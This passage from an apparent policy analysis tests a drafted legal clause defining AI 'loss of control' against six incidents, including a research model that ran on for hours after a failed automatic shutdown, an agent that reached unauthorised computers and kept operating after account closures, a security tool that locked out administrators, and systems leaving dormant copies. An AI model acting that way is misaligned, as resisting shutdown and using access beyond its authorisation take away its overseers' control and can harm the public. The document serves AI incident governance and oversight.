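2. Severity floor: unless someone stops it, the system is likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in economic loss, counting harm in all countries.
3. Persistence: the system is still acting one hour after the first attempt to stop it, or nobody has a workable way to try.
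4. Trigger: a developer, operator or hosting company shall notify the Agency within 24 hours of learning that an attempt to stop a system has failed, or that a system has reached computers or money its operator did not authorise it to use.
5. Decider: the Agency's director shall decide within 48 hours of the notification whether the event is a loss of control, and shall publish the reasons. The director may order provisional measures in the meantime.
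6. Residual rule: if no other body accepts a notified event in writing within six hours, the Agency shall handle it until a minister assigns it elsewhere.

The trigger has no severity floor, so the Agency hears about near misses. Where a severity floor does apply, it uses California's figures but counts all economic loss, not only property damage.

### The six cases under the clause

| Case | Duty to notify | Loss of control | What people could still dispute |
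|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No | No | Very little |
| Research model | Yes | No | Whether large harm was likely |
| Cyberattack campaign | Arguable | No | Who the operator was |
| Released agent | Arguable | No | Whether an attempt to stop it "failed" |
| Lock-out | Yes | Yes, if the director expects it to last | The forecast of losses |
| Gradual handover | No | No | Whether the law should cover it |

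The deleted database is no longer hard to classify. Lemkin had given the agent access to the database, nobody tried and failed to stop the agent, and the loss was tiny. The classification doesn't depend on whether he could "reliably" direct the agent.

OpenAI would have had to notify the Agency about the research model by 21 September or soon after. It published its technical report on 25 September, according to Kahn. If the failed automatic shutdown counts as an attempt to stop the model, the case also passes the persistence test, because Forkast's figure of two and a half hours exceeds the one hour allowed. The case fails on severity, since a few queries to a chatbot were unlikely to cost anyone $1 billion. No one would need to argue about "severe", "reliably" or deception.

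The dispute then becomes factual. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Thieves stole about $1.5 billion from one such exchange in February 2025. The severity test would have been much harder to apply if the director had learned of an attempt like that on the second day without knowing whether the same agent was involved or how close it had come to succeeding.

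The cyberattack campaign is not a loss of control under the clause, because the harm was far below the floor. It is less clear whether anyone had to notify the Agency, because that depends on who counts as the operator. If it is whoever gives the instructions, the attackers were the operators and had authorised every break-in, but if it is Anthropic, which provides the model and forbids such use, the model had reached dozens of computers without the operator's permission. Defining "operator" as the person giving the instructions would settle this and leave the case to the police and the cybersecurity agency, which already have mandates to handle it.

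In the lock-out, the clause replaces three disputed phrases ("severe", "clear path" and "extremely costly") with a forecast. Losses of $3 billion over 42 days come to about $71 million a day. If the operator took the full 24 hours to notify the Agency and the director took the full 48 to decide, the decision would come after three days, when losses stood at about $214 million. Losses would pass $1 billion only after two weeks. The director therefore has to predict whether removal will take longer than that, and a port authority that promised to finish in ten days could argue that no loss of control had occurred. The forecast is still an improvement on the disputed phrases, because engineers can give evidence about how long it takes to rebuild a machine, while no evidence can show what "severe" means.

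The gradual handover is now clearly outside the definition, because each system acts within its operator's limits and no attempt to stop one has failed. That ends the dispute about wording but leaves nobody responsible for the risk, because the residual rule applies only to notified events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, modelled on stock exchanges' trading halts. These suit trading programs that drive each other into a crash within seconds, but they could do little about 15 years of decisions that each seemed sensible. Leaving this case to a separate mandate is therefore probably right.

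The clause leaves real doubt about whether an event counts as loss of control in only one of the six cases. By itself, this is weak support for the clause, since the Consensus and SB 53 also have one arguable entry each, and a definition that excluded everything would have none. The clause's wording also came after the cases, so a fairer test would use events that its drafter had never heard of.

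### New errors

The worst new error concerns the released agent. The Report, the Consensus and the EU Code all cover it, but the clause does not, because an agent that sells programming jobs is unlikely to kill 50 people. The Agency might not hear about it either, because each hosting company that closes the agent's account has succeeded in stopping it on its own servers, so no company learns of a failed attempt. By the time the agent does something dangerous, it may have had a year to spread. Casper and Mindermann warn that the risks of downloadable models spread irreversibly once the weights are public, so waiting for harm is a bad policy here.

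One remedy is to drop the severity floor for any system that has survived every attempt to stop it for, say, 30 days. This would cover the agent, but it would also give officials emergency powers over a program that has done no damage. A milder remedy would let anyone notify the Agency of such systems, require the Agency to track them, and reserve its strongest powers for those likely to cause harm above the floor. This seems the better start, provided the Agency can also order hosting companies to share what they know about the agent's accounts.

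The trigger would also produce many notifications. An agent that opens a free account on a website without permission would meet it, because the agent has reached a computer that its operator did not authorise it to use. As part of its own review, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by late October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If other bodies declined most of these cases, the residual rule would send those to the Agency. Letting companies report minor cases together once a month would help, but it would require a definition of "minor".

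The persistence test also has a gap. Stix and colleagues divide persistence into the difficulty of preventing the AI system from doing further harm and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has already started. The clause tests only the first. Suppose an AI system sends false commands to a power grid and engineers switch it off after ten minutes, but the grid goes on failing for a week. Under the clause, this is not a loss of control, however many people die. Excluding this case is defensible if the grid's own emergency service can take over, but dangerous if that service needs AI experts whom only the Agency employs.

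The clause also lacks a rule for when a loss of control ends. In the lock-out, the loss of control might continue after the engineers have rebuilt the last machine. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a system that works against the people removing it might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once they relax. The paper therefore treats containing a system and eliminating the threat as separate steps, and recommends completing both before lifting the restrictions. It also recommends different responses to adversarial and accidental incidents, because an adversary adapts. The clause can cover an event regardless of its cause, but the Agency would have to start investigating the cause almost immediately.

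Finally, paragraph 1 rewards operators for giving vague instructions. If the port had told its security tool to protect the network by any means necessary, the tool would arguably have stayed within its limits when it locked the administrators out. A careless operator would then have a better defence than a careful one. Extending the paragraph to limits that "a reasonable operator would have set" would close the loophole, but the director or a court would again have to interpret a general word, in this case "reasonable".
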